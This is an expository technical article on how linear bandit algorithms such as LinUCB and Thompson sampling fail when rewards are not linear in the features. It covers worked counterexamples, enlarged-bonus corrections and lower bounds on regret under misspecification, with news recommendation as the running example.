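# Linear Bandit Algorithms When Rewards Are Not Linear: Failures and Robust Methods

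## What is a linear bandit, and what does it mean for the linear model to be wrong?

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options and sees only the outcome of the one it picks. Herbert Robbins introduced the standard version in 1952. In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K actions and receives a random reward, whose average depends on the action and is unknown at the start. In a linear bandit, each action also has d known numbers, called features, and the algorithm assumes that the expected reward is a linear function of them. This lets the learner use what it finds out about one action to estimate the rewards of others with similar features. The assumption is rarely exactly true, and the learner can lose a lot of reward when it is wrong.

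News recommendation is the classic application. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies the "Today" panel on Yahoo's front page, which displays one article prominently. For each visitor, the algorithm picks that article from the current pool, using what Yahoo knows about the visitor and each article. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's expected reward is its click-through rate. Nobody learns whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. This is a contextual bandit because visitors and articles change from round to round, so the set of available actions in round t, written 𝒜ₜ, can change too.

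Write μ(a) for the expected reward of action a, and aₜ for the action the learner takes in round t. The regret after T rounds is the expected reward lost by not always taking the best available action:

R(T) = E[ Σₜ ( max over a in 𝒜ₜ of μ(a) − μ(aₜ) ) ].

Regret of order √T means the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T, so the learner eventually does almost as well as someone who knew all the click rates. Linear regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never goes to zero. For example, a learner that forever shows an article with a 4% click rate when another would get 5% loses, on average, one click per hundred visitors.

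### Why features help

Any bandit algorithm must balance exploitation (taking the action that looks best so far) against exploration (trying others in case the estimates are wrong). The Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) algorithm does this without using features. For each action, it computes the average reward so far and adds an exploration bonus of about √(log T / n), where n is the number of times it has taken that action. It then takes the action with the highest total, which may be high because the average is high or because UCB has rarely tried that action.

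As long as every true mean lies within its confidence interval, each round in which UCB picks a worse action adds at most twice that action's bonus to the regret, since otherwise the best action would have had a higher estimate plus bonus. An action's bonus shrinks like 1/√n with its number of tries n, and the sum of 1/√i for i from 1 to n is about 2√n. Over K actions whose tries add up to T, the sum of the √n terms is at most √(KT). Regret is therefore of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, and no algorithm does substantially better without further information about the rewards.

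UCB has to try every action many times, which is impractical for a site with K = 100,000 items. The regret of linear methods depends on d instead of K, and is about d√T. This is smaller than UCB's √(KT) only when d² is smaller than K. At d = 100, the linear bound is about a third of UCB's when K = 100,000, and the two are equal when K = 10,000. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, give typical sizes for news data, with d in the hundreds and the number of articles two or three orders of magnitude larger. Giving every action its own feature makes d equal to K, so the linear bound becomes K√T, which is worse than the bound for ignoring the features. Linear methods have a smaller bound when the number of actions per round is finite. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved a bound of order √(dT) up to logarithmic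 factors, with a lower bound of the same order. At d = 100 and K = 100,000, that is about 30 times smaller than √(KT).

### How LinUCB works

LinUCB, named by Li and colleagues, applies the UCB idea to a linear model. In *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári called their version OFUL, for "optimism in the face of uncertainty", and supplied the confidence set that most later analyses use.

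From here on, a stands for an action's feature vector, which in the news case can combine facts about the visitor and the article. The model for the reward is

rₜ = ⟨aₜ, θ⟩ + ηₜ,

where θ is an unknown vector of d weights, ⟨a, θ⟩ is the sum of the features times their weights, and ηₜ is noise with mean zero. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The assumption that some θ gives every action's expected reward exactly is called realizability.

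In round t the algorithm does the following.

1. It forms the matrix Gₜ₋₁ = λI + Σ aₛaₛᵀ, where the sum runs over the past rounds s and λ > 0 is a small constant. This matrix records which directions of feature space the past actions have covered, and how heavily.
2. It computes the regularised least-squares estimate θ̂ₜ₋₁ = Gₜ₋₁⁻¹ Σ aₛrₛ. This is the weight vector that minimises the squared prediction error on past rewards plus a penalty λ‖θ‖².
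3. It draws an ellipsoid around the estimate, consisting of all vectors v with (v − θ̂ₜ₋₁)ᵀGₜ₋₁(v − θ̂ₜ₋₁) ≤ β². The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide in the others.
4. For each available action it computes ⟨a, θ̂ₜ₋₁⟩ + β‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is measured in the G⁻¹ norm, that is, ‖a‖ = √(aᵀGₜ₋₁⁻¹a). This total is exactly the highest reward that any weight vector in the ellipsoid would predict for a.
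5. It takes the action with the highest total, observes the reward and updates G and the estimate.

Suppose d = 2 and λ = 1, and the algorithm has taken the action (1, 0) a hundred times and nothing else. Then G is diagonal with entries 101 and 1. The bonus of (1, 0) has fallen to about 0.1β, while that of (0, 1) is still β. The action (0.8, 0) has a bonus of only about 0.08β, even though the algorithm has never taken it, because under the linear model the hundred observations of (1, 0) also provide an estimate of its expected reward. Sharing information between actions this way lets the algorithm explore less than UCB, but it also makes the algorithm vulnerable when the model is wrong.

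Choosing β takes some care. The algorithm picks its actions in response to earlier noisy rewards, so the rows of the regression are not independent of the noise, and textbook confidence intervals do not apply. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list the LinUCB paper of Li and colleagues among several that overlooked this. Their own remedy treats the accumulated noise Σ ηₛaₛ as a martingale, a random process whose expected next step is always zero, and bounds its size in the G⁻¹ norm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid in every round at once if

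β = R √( log(det Gₜ₋₁ / λᵈ) + 2 log(1/δ) ) + √λ S,

where S is an upper bound on the length of θ. The determinant grows at most polynomially in t, so β is of order R√(d log T).

### Why regret is about d√T when the model is right

The first of the standard argument's two parts is optimism. If θ lies in the ellipsoid, the total that LinUCB computes for the best action is at least that action's true expected reward. LinUCB chose aₜ because aₜ had the highest total, so the best action's true expected reward is at most ⟨aₜ, θ̂ₜ₋₁⟩ + β‖aₜ‖. The estimate for aₜ is off by at most β‖aₜ‖, so the loss in round t is at most 2β‖aₜ‖. The loss can therefore be large only in rounds where LinUCB was very uncertain about the action it took, and it learns the most from those rounds.

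The second part shows that it cannot stay uncertain for long. Taking action aₜ multiplies the determinant of G by exactly 1 + ‖aₜ‖². If the features have length at most L, the determinant after T rounds is at most (λ + TL²/d)ᵈ, so there is a limit on how often large factors can occur. The same three authors work this out in a longer companion paper, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), where the bound on the sum of squared bonuses reads, in the present notation,

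Σₜ min(1, ‖aₜ‖²) ≤ 2 log(det G_T / λᵈ) ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a bound on the sum of squares into a bound on the sum itself, which introduces a factor of √T. Regret is then at most about 2β√(2dT log T). One factor of √d comes from β and another from the sum of bonuses, so the bound is d√T up to logarithms. For large action sets such as the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, every algorithm has regret of this order on some problem.

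This argument uses realizability only to claim that θ lies in the ellipsoid. The bound on the sum of squared bonuses follows from geometry alone, so it holds for any rewards.

### The misspecified model

When no weight vector fits exactly, the expected reward has an extra term:

rₜ = ⟨aₜ, θ⟩ + Δ(aₜ) + ηₜ, with |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

The deviation Δ(a) of action a is its true expected reward minus the value the linear approximation gives it. The misspecification level ε is the largest absolute deviation over all actions, with θ chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. Regret is defined as before, so the learner is still compared with the action that has the highest true expected reward. Some other work on contextual bandits assumes nothing about the rewards but compares the learner only with the best policy in a given class, which may be poor.

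Both Δ and η move observed rewards away from the linear prediction, but averaging repeated observations reduces the noise η and not the deviation Δ. Suppose an article has a true click rate of 5% and the linear approximation gives 4%. A single click-or-no-click observation has a standard deviation of about 0.22. After 10,000 showings, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.002, so the learner has a precise estimate of the click rate, but the linear approximation is still off by 0.01.

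This would be harmless if the learner used each article's own average only for that article. UCB does just that, and its averages converge to the true click rates, deviations and all. LinUCB pools the data. Its estimation error is

θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ aₛηₛ + G⁻¹ Σ aₛΔ(aₛ) − λG⁻¹θ.

The formula for β accounts for the first and last terms but not the middle one. Through the middle term, the deviations of frequently shown articles affect the algorithm's predictions for articles it has never shown. After t rounds, this term can shift the prediction for any action b by as much as ε√t ‖b‖, while the formula allows for an error of β‖b‖. Once t exceeds β²/ε², the true θ may lie outside the ellipsoid. With six features, clicks as rewards and tens of millions of rounds, β is around 5, so a deviation of one percentage point can matter after about 250,000 visitors. For comparison, Li and colleagues had about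 36 million logged events from a single week.

Misspecification harms ordinary regression much less than it harms a bandit learner. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) compare the two cases in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model*. If the training and test points come from the same distribution, least squares on n points has an average squared error of order d/n + ε², so the misspecification term is not multiplied by d. A low average error does not protect a bandit learner, because it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, and a single badly overestimated action can lead it to choose badly.

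### Where deviations come from

People usually design features to describe things well, without much regard for whether rewards are linear in them. When choosing the Yahoo features, for example, Li and colleagues started with 1,193 numbers per visitor (age band, gender, location, past behaviour on Yahoo) and 83 per article. They fitted a click model to data from September 2008, used it to sort visitors into five groups, and kept six numbers per visitor: the degrees of membership in the five groups and a constant. They did this partly to reduce the data stored and retrieved for every visitor in a live service. Two visitors with the same six numbers get the same prediction for a given article, however much their tastes differ. A click rate also has to lie between 0 and 1, but a linear function can go outside that range. An imperfect linear model can still be useful. When Li and colleagues replayed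 logged traffic from May 2009, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm without features.

Omitted interactions are another source of misspecification. Suppose the features describe the visitor and the article separately, and a single weight vector applies to all articles. The prediction is then a visitor part plus an article part, so every visitor gets the same ranking of articles. If two visitors have opposite preferences between two articles, and each clicks on one article 10% of the time and on the other 2%, the best model of this kind predicts 6% everywhere, and ε is 0.04. Adding one feature that records whether visitor and article match brings ε to zero. In one version of LinUCB, Li and colleagues included 36 such products of visitor and article features. Extra features never increase ε, and *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) includes a proof of this for a sequence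 of models that keep more and more of the feature dimensions. But extra features raise d, which increases the regret the learner would have even if the model were exact.

Features can also be noisy. If the reward is linear in a visitor's true interests x but the system records x + ζ, the linear prediction is off by ⟨ζ, θ⟩. Ghosh and colleagues point out that even a little such noise moves the expected rewards outside the set a linear model can represent. The noise also tends to affect all actions at once.

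Finally, θ may change over time, for example when news goes stale. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) divides time into blocks and treats the drift within each block as a deviation from a fixed linear model, so that methods for misspecified rewards also apply to changing rewards.

### Four ways to measure the error

The most common measure is the uniform level ε, which in a contextual problem is the worst deviation over all contexts and actions, including those that never come up. Recent papers such as *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) still use it. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) also lets an action's deviation change from round to round, as long as it stays within ε. A guarantee in terms of ε doesn't require knowing which visitors will arrive, but one odd visitor type can make ε large.

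*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) measures misspecification as an average over the contexts that actually occur. For a given θ, it takes the largest squared deviation among the available actions in each round, averages these over the T rounds, and takes the square root. The average level is the smallest value this gives over all θ, and it never exceeds the uniform level. If the linear model is exact for 99% of visitors and off by 0.3 for the remaining 1%, the uniform level can be as high as 0.3, while the average level is at most 0.03. The average is over contexts only, so the worst available action in each round still counts in full.

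Another measure of misspecification is the number of actions that deviate from the linear model. A sparse deviation affects only a few actions, perhaps a single article that is far more popular than its features suggest. (This is different from a sparse parameter, where few of the features matter.) Minimising the count and minimising the uniform level can lead to different choices of θ. Suppose many articles have the same single feature, and all have expected reward 0.5 except for one at 0.9. Predicting 0.5 leaves one deviation, of 0.4. Predicting 0.7 makes the largest deviation as small as possible, at 0.2, but every article then deviates. Ghosh and colleagues define the opposite case, non-sparse deviation, by drawing d + 1 actions at random, fitting a linear model exactly to d of them, and predicting the last. The deviation is non-sparse if the prediction is wrong by at least some fixed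 amount with high probability. A single unusual article does not meet this definition, because most draws do not include it. The distinction matters because a learner can detect an error that affects almost every action, but may never sample the one article that deviates.

The last measure compares an action's deviation with its suboptimality gap, which is the difference between the best action's expected reward and that of the action. Deviations of 0.01 cannot reverse the order of two articles whose click rates differ by 0.05, but they can if the rates differ by 0.005. A large absolute error may therefore do no harm if it affects clearly bad actions. Regret stays sublinear under suitable conditions on the size of the deviations relative to the gaps.

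Knowing the size of the error would help in choosing a method, but the size is generally unknown in advance. Foster and colleagues remark that it appears impossible to estimate either the uniform or the average level without knowing μ. Both levels involve a maximum over actions, including those the learner has never tried.

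## Why does LinUCB fail when rewards are not linear?

LinUCB's exploration bonus shrinks as data accumulates, but the error in its reward estimates caused by deviations from linearity does not. The bonus can therefore become too small to make up for this error, and LinUCB can keep choosing a poor action indefinitely.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Deviations add the term G⁻¹ Σ aₛΔ(aₛ) to the least-squares estimate. Suppose LinUCB takes each action a in a fixed proportion p(a) of the rounds. After t rounds, G is about t Σ p(a)aaᵀ, and the sum Σ aₛΔ(aₛ) is about t Σ p(a)aΔ(a). The factors of t cancel, so the bias tends to the vector

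( Σ p(a)aaᵀ )⁻¹ Σ p(a)aΔ(a).

More data of the same kind does not change this bias vector, but the bonus β‖a‖ falls roughly like 1/√t in every direction that LinUCB keeps sampling. The confidence ellipsoid therefore shrinks around θ plus the bias and eventually excludes θ.

When θ is outside the confidence ellipsoid, optimism can fail, and so can the bound on the error in the chosen action's estimate. LinUCB's confidence intervals still shrink as fast as they would with linear rewards.

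Excluding θ reduces LinUCB's reward only if the bias changes which action has the highest total. Whether that happens depends on the proportions p(a), which LinUCB determines through its choices. A biased estimate affects which actions it takes, and those actions supply the data for the next estimate.

### An example with two actions

Ghosh and colleagues proved that LinUCB can have linear regret with only two actions and one feature. The feature is 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, so a linear model's prediction for action 2 is always twice its prediction for action 1. Suppose the true expected rewards are −1 and −0.5. Action 2 is better, but any negative weight θ makes action 1 look better. The weight that minimizes the larger of the two errors is θ = −0.5, which predicts −0.5 and −1, so ε = 0.5.

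After n₁ plays of action 1 and n₂ plays of action 2, the least-squares estimate, ignoring noise and the small constant λ, is

θ̂ = −(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ + 4n₂).

The estimate θ̂ is −1 if LinUCB has only played action 1, −0.25 if it has only played action 2, and in between for any mix. LinUCB's upper confidence bound is θ̂ + β/√G for action 1 and exactly twice that for action 2, so it takes action 2 as long as θ̂ + β/√G is positive. But G is at least t, so β/√G eventually falls below 0.25 and the sum becomes negative. From then on, LinUCB takes action 1 and loses 0.5 per round.

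The table shows how LinUCB runs on this problem with λ = S = R = 1 and δ = 0.01, without random noise in the rewards.

| Rounds so far | Prediction for action 1 (true value −1) | Prediction for action 2 (true value −0.5) | Total for action 1 | Total for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| 200 | −0.41 | −0.81 | −0.18 | −0.37 |
| 1,000 | −0.77 | −1.55 | −0.63 | −1.27 |
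| 10,000 | −0.97 | −1.94 | −0.92 | −1.84 |

LinUCB starts with action 2, the better action, because its larger feature gives it the larger bonus. After taking it 97 times, LinUCB predicts its reward correctly, but it also predicts −0.25 for action 1, which it has never tried, so it switches. Action 1's reward is actually −1, and each time LinUCB observes it, the prediction for action 2 falls by twice as much as the prediction for action 1. After 10,000 rounds, LinUCB predicts −1.94 for action 2, although the 97 rewards it observed from that action average −0.5. UCB, which keeps a separate average for each action, would soon settle on action 2.

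At round 200, LinUCB fails because it overestimates action 1 by far more than that action's bonus. The total for action 2 is still above its true reward. By round 1,000, the confidence interval for θ runs from −0.91 to −0.63 and excludes −0.5. The total for action 2 is then −1.27, well below its true reward, so optimism has failed.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if LinUCB plays action 1 almost all the time for a long initial stretch, then with high probability it keeps playing action 1. That assumption is unnecessary for the rewards used here, because LinUCB ends up playing action 1 even after starting with action 2.

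Adding 2 to both rewards, which makes them 1 and 1.5, removes the problem. The estimate is then positive for any mix of plays, so LinUCB takes action 2 throughout. The rewards still do not fit a linear model, with ε about 0.17. LinUCB does well on some misspecified problems, so linear regret under model error is a worst-case result, as *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) also describes it.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried LinUCB on data from Yahoo's Learning to Rank Challenge, where each row describes a query and a document and has a rating from 0 to 4. They grouped 20,000 rows into 500 clusters and treated each cluster as an action, with its average rating as the expected reward. A linear fit to 50 features was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst, against an average reward of 1.13. LinUCB had higher regret than UCB, but this is only weak evidence that misspecification was the cause.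 With d = 50 and K = 500, LinUCB's bound of d√T is more than twice UCB's bound of √(KT), so the worst-case bounds would favour UCB even if the rewards were linear. Ghosh and colleagues also picked the 50 features at random from 700, and carefully chosen ones might have fitted better.

### When early errors mislead later choices

In the two-action example, the loss per round is no larger than ε. If the rewards were −0.02 and −0.01, ε would be 0.01 and LinUCB would lose 0.01 per round. The loss can be much larger when the action set changes between rounds. Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and no noise in which arbitrarily small deviations from linearity lead to a large loss. The weights are θ = (1/2, −1/2), and the actions are as follows.

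| Action | When it is available | Linear part | Deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ε, 0) | odd rounds up to T/2 | ε/2 | −ε | −ε/2 |
| (0, ε) | even rounds up to T/2 | −ε/2 | ε | ε/2 |
| (2, 1) | every round after T/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0) | every round after T/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first half there is only one action per round, so LinUCB has no choice to make and incurs no regret. But the rewards it observes are perfectly fitted by the weights (−1/2, 1/2), which are the true weights with their signs reversed. The tiny deviations from linearity have this effect because the features are also tiny, and an error of ε in the reward of an action with feature ε shifts the estimated weight by 1.

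With λ = 1, each diagonal entry of G at the halfway point is 1 + Tε²/4, and the other entries are zero. The prediction for (2, 1) is

−(Tε²/8) / (1 + Tε²/4),

which tends to −1/2 as T grows. (The paper prints −1 for this limit and T/2 for the regret. The correct values are −1/2 and T/4, and the conclusion is the same.) The bonus for (2, 1) is at most β√(20/(Tε²)), which tends to zero. The action (0, 0) always has a total of exactly zero, so for large T LinUCB prefers it to (2, 1) and loses 1/2 in that round. Taking (0, 0) adds nothing to G or to the estimate, so LinUCB makes the same choice in every remaining round. Its regret is about T/4.

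LinUCB loses 1/2 per round in the second half, however small ε is. A smaller ε means the problem must run longer before LinUCB fails, because T has to exceed roughly 80β²/ε². With the β that Lattimore and colleagues use, that is about 530,000 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 70 million for ε = 0.01. For any fixed ε > 0, LinUCB loses an average of 1/4 per round over a long enough problem of this kind. Therefore, no bound proportional to ε can hold for unmodified LinUCB with changing action sets, even if the bound allows for logarithms of T.

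The example is contrived because the deviations have exactly the signs needed to reverse the weights, and the later actions have far larger features than the earlier ones. Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, expect LinUCB to perform well on less pathological problems. A milder version could still occur in a real system, for instance one that learned from visitors with little recorded activity and then had to serve very active ones.

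### Enlarging the bonus

Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding a third term to the total, which becomes

⟨a, θ̂ₜ₋₁⟩ + β‖a‖ + ε Σₛ |aᵀGₜ₋₁⁻¹aₛ|,

where the sum runs over the past rounds s. The deviations shift the prediction for a by Σₛ aᵀG⁻¹aₛΔ(aₛ), and since no deviation exceeds ε, the new term is at least as large as this shift. It is equal to the shift if every deviation has size ε and the same sign as aᵀG⁻¹aₛ. A learner that knows nothing about the deviations except their maximum size therefore cannot safely use a smaller correction.

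In the contextual example, the sum for (2, 1) is (3Tε/4)/(1 + Tε²/4), which tends to 3/ε as T grows. The correction tends to 3 and the total to −1/2 + 3 = 2.5. This is above zero, so the repaired algorithm takes (2, 1) and earns 1/2. The correction is larger than necessary here. The actual shift is only −1, because the deviations of (ε, 0) lower the prediction by 2 and those of (0, ε) raise it by 1.

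The repair also works in the two-action example. As long as the algorithm has taken only action 2, the correction exactly cancels the negative estimate. This leaves both actions with a positive bonus, and the bonus for action 2 is twice as large. The algorithm therefore keeps taking action 2, the better action, with high probability even when the rewards are noisy.

The regret bound follows the usual proof with one extra sum. Assume that λ is at least L², so that ‖aₜ‖ never exceeds 1. With high probability the enlarged bonus covers both the noise and the deviations, so every action's total is at least ⟨a, θ⟩. The best action's expected reward is at most ε above its linear value, and hence at most ε above the highest total, which belongs to aₜ. The total for aₜ exceeds ⟨aₜ, θ⟩ by at most twice its enlarged bonus, and ⟨aₜ, θ⟩ exceeds the true expected reward of aₜ by at most ε. The loss in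 round t is therefore at most

2ε + 2β‖aₜ‖ + 2ε Σₛ |aₜᵀGₜ₋₁⁻¹aₛ|.

Over T rounds, the first term adds up to 2εT, and the second to order d√T log T, as in the linear case. For the third, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σₛ |aₜᵀG⁻¹aₛ| ≤ √t · √( aₜᵀG⁻¹ (Σₛ aₛaₛᵀ) G⁻¹aₜ ) ≤ √t ‖aₜ‖,

because the matrix in the inner brackets is G − λI, which is no larger than G. Replacing √t with √T and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again to the sum over t gives

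Σₜ √t ‖aₜ‖ ≤ √T · √T · √( Σₜ ‖aₜ‖² ) ≤ T √( 2d log(1 + TL²/(λd)) ).

The last step is the bound on the sum of squared bonuses, which holds for any rewards. Altogether, regret is of order

d√T log T + εT√(d log T).

The second term still grows in proportion to T, or slightly faster, but it is now proportional to ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it corresponds to a loss of up to ε√d per round, which is 10ε when d = 100. When there are very many actions, any algorithm must lose more than ε per round in the worst case.

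Zanette and colleagues derived a simpler correction from work on reinforcement learning, where actions also affect which situations come next. Their algorithm, ELEANOR, plans over several steps. When there is only one step, it becomes LinUCB with β + ε√t in place of β. The Cauchy–Schwarz step above shows that the extra bonus ε√t‖a‖ is never smaller than the correction of Lattimore and colleagues, so it is also safe. With this bonus, the total for (2, 1) in the contextual example tends to about 2.7 instead of 2.5. Regret has the same order, d√T + εT√d up to logarithms.

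The bonus ε√t‖a‖ can be very large for an action unlike any the algorithm has taken before. But taking such an action shrinks the bonus in its direction, so the algorithm cannot often take actions with a very large bonus. On average, ‖aₜ‖ is about √(d/t), so the bonus is about ε√d for the actions the algorithm takes.

The simpler bonus also takes less computation. Takemori and Sato (2020), in *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits*, point out that computing the sum over past rounds takes time proportional to t for every action in every round. They propose multiplying ε‖a‖ by a running total of the past values of ‖aₛ‖ instead, so the time per action does not depend on t. Their regret bound has a misspecification term of order εdT, which is a factor of √d worse. The ε√t correction avoids this extra factor and takes no more computation.

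### Both corrections need ε

In the two-action example, ε is 0.5. If the learner assumes 0.4, the correction no longer cancels the negative estimate. With the same settings as before, the algorithm switches to action 1 after about 2,800 rounds and stays there, so the smaller correction only delays the failure.

Overestimating ε also hurts performance. Suppose the two features are the same, but the rewards are exactly linear with θ = −0.1, so action 1 gives −0.1 and action 2 gives −0.2. Ordinary LinUCB eventually settles on action 1. But if the learner assumes ε = 0.5, the correction adds about 0.25 to an estimate of −0.1 as long as the learner takes only action 2. The result stays positive, so the algorithm takes action 2 forever and incurs regret of 0.1 per round.

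Takemori and Sato study a case where the learner can choose ε. The reward is a smooth but nonlinear function of the action, with a known bound on how rough it can be. They approximate it by a linear combination of D simpler functions, and a smaller ε requires a larger D. If ε is of order 1/√T, the misspecification term is only of order D√T, and for very smooth functions D grows only like a power of log T. In simulations with about 1,000 actions and 5,000 rounds, their algorithm had almost the same regret as IGP-UCB, a standard method for smooth rewards. With one of the two types of function they tried, it finished in 30 seconds or less, compared with about an hour and a half for IGP-UCB. The learner can't choose ε this way with news features, because nobody knows how far click rates are from linear.

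### Deviations small enough to ignore

With a fixed action set, ordinary LinUCB needs no correction if the deviations are small enough. Gopalan, Maillard and Zaki (2016), in *Low-rank Bandits with Latent Mixtures*, proved that its regret is still of order d√T, up to logarithms, if

‖Δ‖₂ < min over a ≠ a* of ⟨a* − a, θ⟩ / ( 2α‖a* − a‖₂ ).

Here a* is the action with the highest true expected reward, and this action must be unique. ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all K squared deviations. The weights θ can be any vector with Euclidean norm at most S, not only the best uniform fit. The condition can hold only if a* is also the unique best action under the linear approximation, since otherwise the right-hand side is zero or negative.

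The number α depends only on the features. Each set of d rows drawn from the K feature vectors and the d × d identity matrix forms a square matrix, and α is the largest norm among the inverses of those that are invertible. Whatever mix of actions LinUCB has taken, the deviations move its least-squares estimate of the weights by at most α‖Δ‖₂. Under the condition, this shifts the predicted difference between a* and any other action by less than half its size in the linear approximation, so the deviations cannot reverse their ranking.

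The regret bound is then the standard one multiplied by 2ρ′, where ρ′ is the larger of 1 and the largest ratio of an action's true suboptimality gap to its gap in the linear approximation. For example, if two actions have features 1 and 2 and rewards 1 and 1.5, α is 1. Choosing θ = 0.8 gives ‖Δ‖₂ of about 0.22, which is below the limit of 0.4, so the guarantee applies. If the rewards are −1 and −0.5 instead, LinUCB has linear regret, so no choice of θ can meet the condition.

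Lattimore and colleagues object that ‖Δ‖₂ can be as large as ε√K. Suppose there are K = 100,000 articles, and in the linear approximation the second-best article is 0.05 behind the best. Suppose also that the feature vectors of these two articles are a distance of 1 apart. Since α is always at least 1, the limit on ‖Δ‖₂ is at most 0.025. If all articles deviate from the linear approximation by the same amount ε, then ε must be below 0.00008, even though any ε below 0.025 would keep the true order of these two articles the same as their linear order. Similar articles tighten the limit further by increasing α. Two articles with features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are enough to raise α to about 141. The guarantee is therefore of little use for the large action sets that make linear methods attractive.

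The condition better suits the problem Gopalan and colleagues studied, where a system recommends items to users who are mixtures of a few unknown types and has to estimate each item's features from data. The deviations from linearity come from errors in these estimates and shrink as more data arrives, so the condition eventually holds. Gopalan and colleagues warn that their proof may require a very large number of user sessions, although they saw no sign of this in a simulation with 20 users and 200 items.

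### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a common alternative to LinUCB. It draws a random weight vector from a distribution that represents current uncertainty about the weights, then takes the best action for that draw, instead of adding a bonus. In the linear case, the distribution is usually normal, centred on the least-squares estimate, with covariance v²G⁻¹ for some constant v. Ghosh and colleagues left the behaviour of Thompson sampling under misspecification to future work.

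Thompson sampling fails in the two-action example for the same reason as LinUCB. It takes action 2 only if the weight it draws is positive. Ignoring noise and λ, the estimate after t rounds is −t/G, and the draw has standard deviation v/√G. Since G is at most 4t, the estimate is at least √t/(2v) standard deviations below zero, so the probability of a positive draw is at most exp(−t/(8v²)). These probabilities sum to a finite number over all rounds, so Thompson sampling takes the better action only a finite number of times on average and has linear regret.

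Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, analyze Thompson sampling in a simpler setting that is not a linear bandit. The learner chooses between two actions and considers only two models of their rewards, both of which may be wrong. Suppose the models rank the actions differently, and the rewards from each model's top-ranked action fit that model better than the other. The learner then eventually becomes certain of one model. Early luck determines which one, so the learner may take the worse action forever.

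If rewards from each model's preferred action fit the rival model better, the learner keeps switching between the two actions indefinitely, because trusting a model leads it to collect evidence against that model. In the long run it takes the worse action in a fixed share of rounds, so regret is again linear. Dai and colleagues give the example of a seller who underestimates how much higher prices put buyers off. Sales at the high price are worse than both models predict, which favours the model that recommends the low price. Sales at the low price are better than both predict, which favours the model that recommends the high price. In the two-action example, data from either action makes action 1 look better, so LinUCB's failure there involves no luck or switching back and forth.

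A learner can also suffer linear regret if it initially gives too little probability to an action being good. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe actions that succeed half the time and risky actions that may succeed three quarters of the time. If the learner initially gives each risky action a probability of only 1/T² of being that good, the chance that Thompson sampling tries any of them in T rounds is of order 1/T. When a risky action is in fact that good, the learner almost always loses an average of a quarter of a unit of reward per round.

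Takemori and Sato show that widening the distribution of the random draws protects Thompson sampling in the linear case, much as a larger bonus protects LinUCB. They increase the spread by the same ε-dependent amount that they add to LinUCB's bonus. For a finite number K of actions, regret is of order √(log K) · (d√T + εdT), up to logarithms of T. This method also requires the learner to know ε.

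## How much loss can no algorithm avoid?

With a larger exploration bonus, LinUCB no longer gets stuck, but its regret bound still has a term of order ε√d T. Other algorithms cannot do much better in general. An algorithm with very low regret on all linear problems must have regret that grows linearly with T on some problem where a single action deviates from linearity. Even an algorithm that knows ε can lose several times ε per round, because small deviations from a linear model can hide a much better action.

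### A single deviating action

Ghosh and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order d√T on every linear problem, such as LinUCB, has regret that grows linearly with T on some problem where only one action deviates from the linear model. To keep regret that low when there are many actions, an algorithm must leave most of them nearly untried, and one of these could be the best.

Suppose a news site has one good article with a click rate of 1/2 and many ordinary articles with a click rate of 1/4. The good article has features (1, 0) and the others have (0, 1), so the weights (1/2, 1/4) fit exactly. (Ghosh and colleagues use a gap close to 1 instead of 1/4, but the argument is the same.)

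1. **Find a neglected article.** The algorithm's regret is at most αd√T for some constant α. Each showing of an ordinary article costs 1/4, so the algorithm shows ordinary articles at most 4αd√T times in total, on average. If there are c√T of them, at least one, call it x, gets at most 4αd/c showings on average. This is the pigeonhole step, and the number does not depend on T.
2. **Turn averages into probabilities.** By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random number exceeds three times its average with probability at most 1/3. So with probability at least 1/3, the algorithm shows x at most m = 12αd/c times and shows all ordinary articles together at most 12αd√T times.
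3. **Change the neglected article.** Now raise the click rate of x to 3/4, which makes it the best article. Each time the algorithm shows x, a click is three times as likely as before and a non-click is a third as likely. Nothing else changes. Any history with at most m showings of x therefore becomes less likely by a factor of at most 3ᵐ. This is the change-of-measure step. The algorithm still neglects x with probability at least 3⁻ᵐ/3.

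When the algorithm neglects x, it shows the formerly best article in at least T − 12αd√T rounds and loses 1/4 each time. Its regret is therefore at least

(1/12) · 3⁻ᵐ · (T − 12αd√T),

which is linear in T because m does not depend on T. For example, with 12αd√T ordinary articles, m is 1 and the bound is about T/36 for large T. If the algorithm's regret on linear problems includes a factor of log T, as LinUCB's does, the number of articles has to grow by the same factor to keep m fixed.

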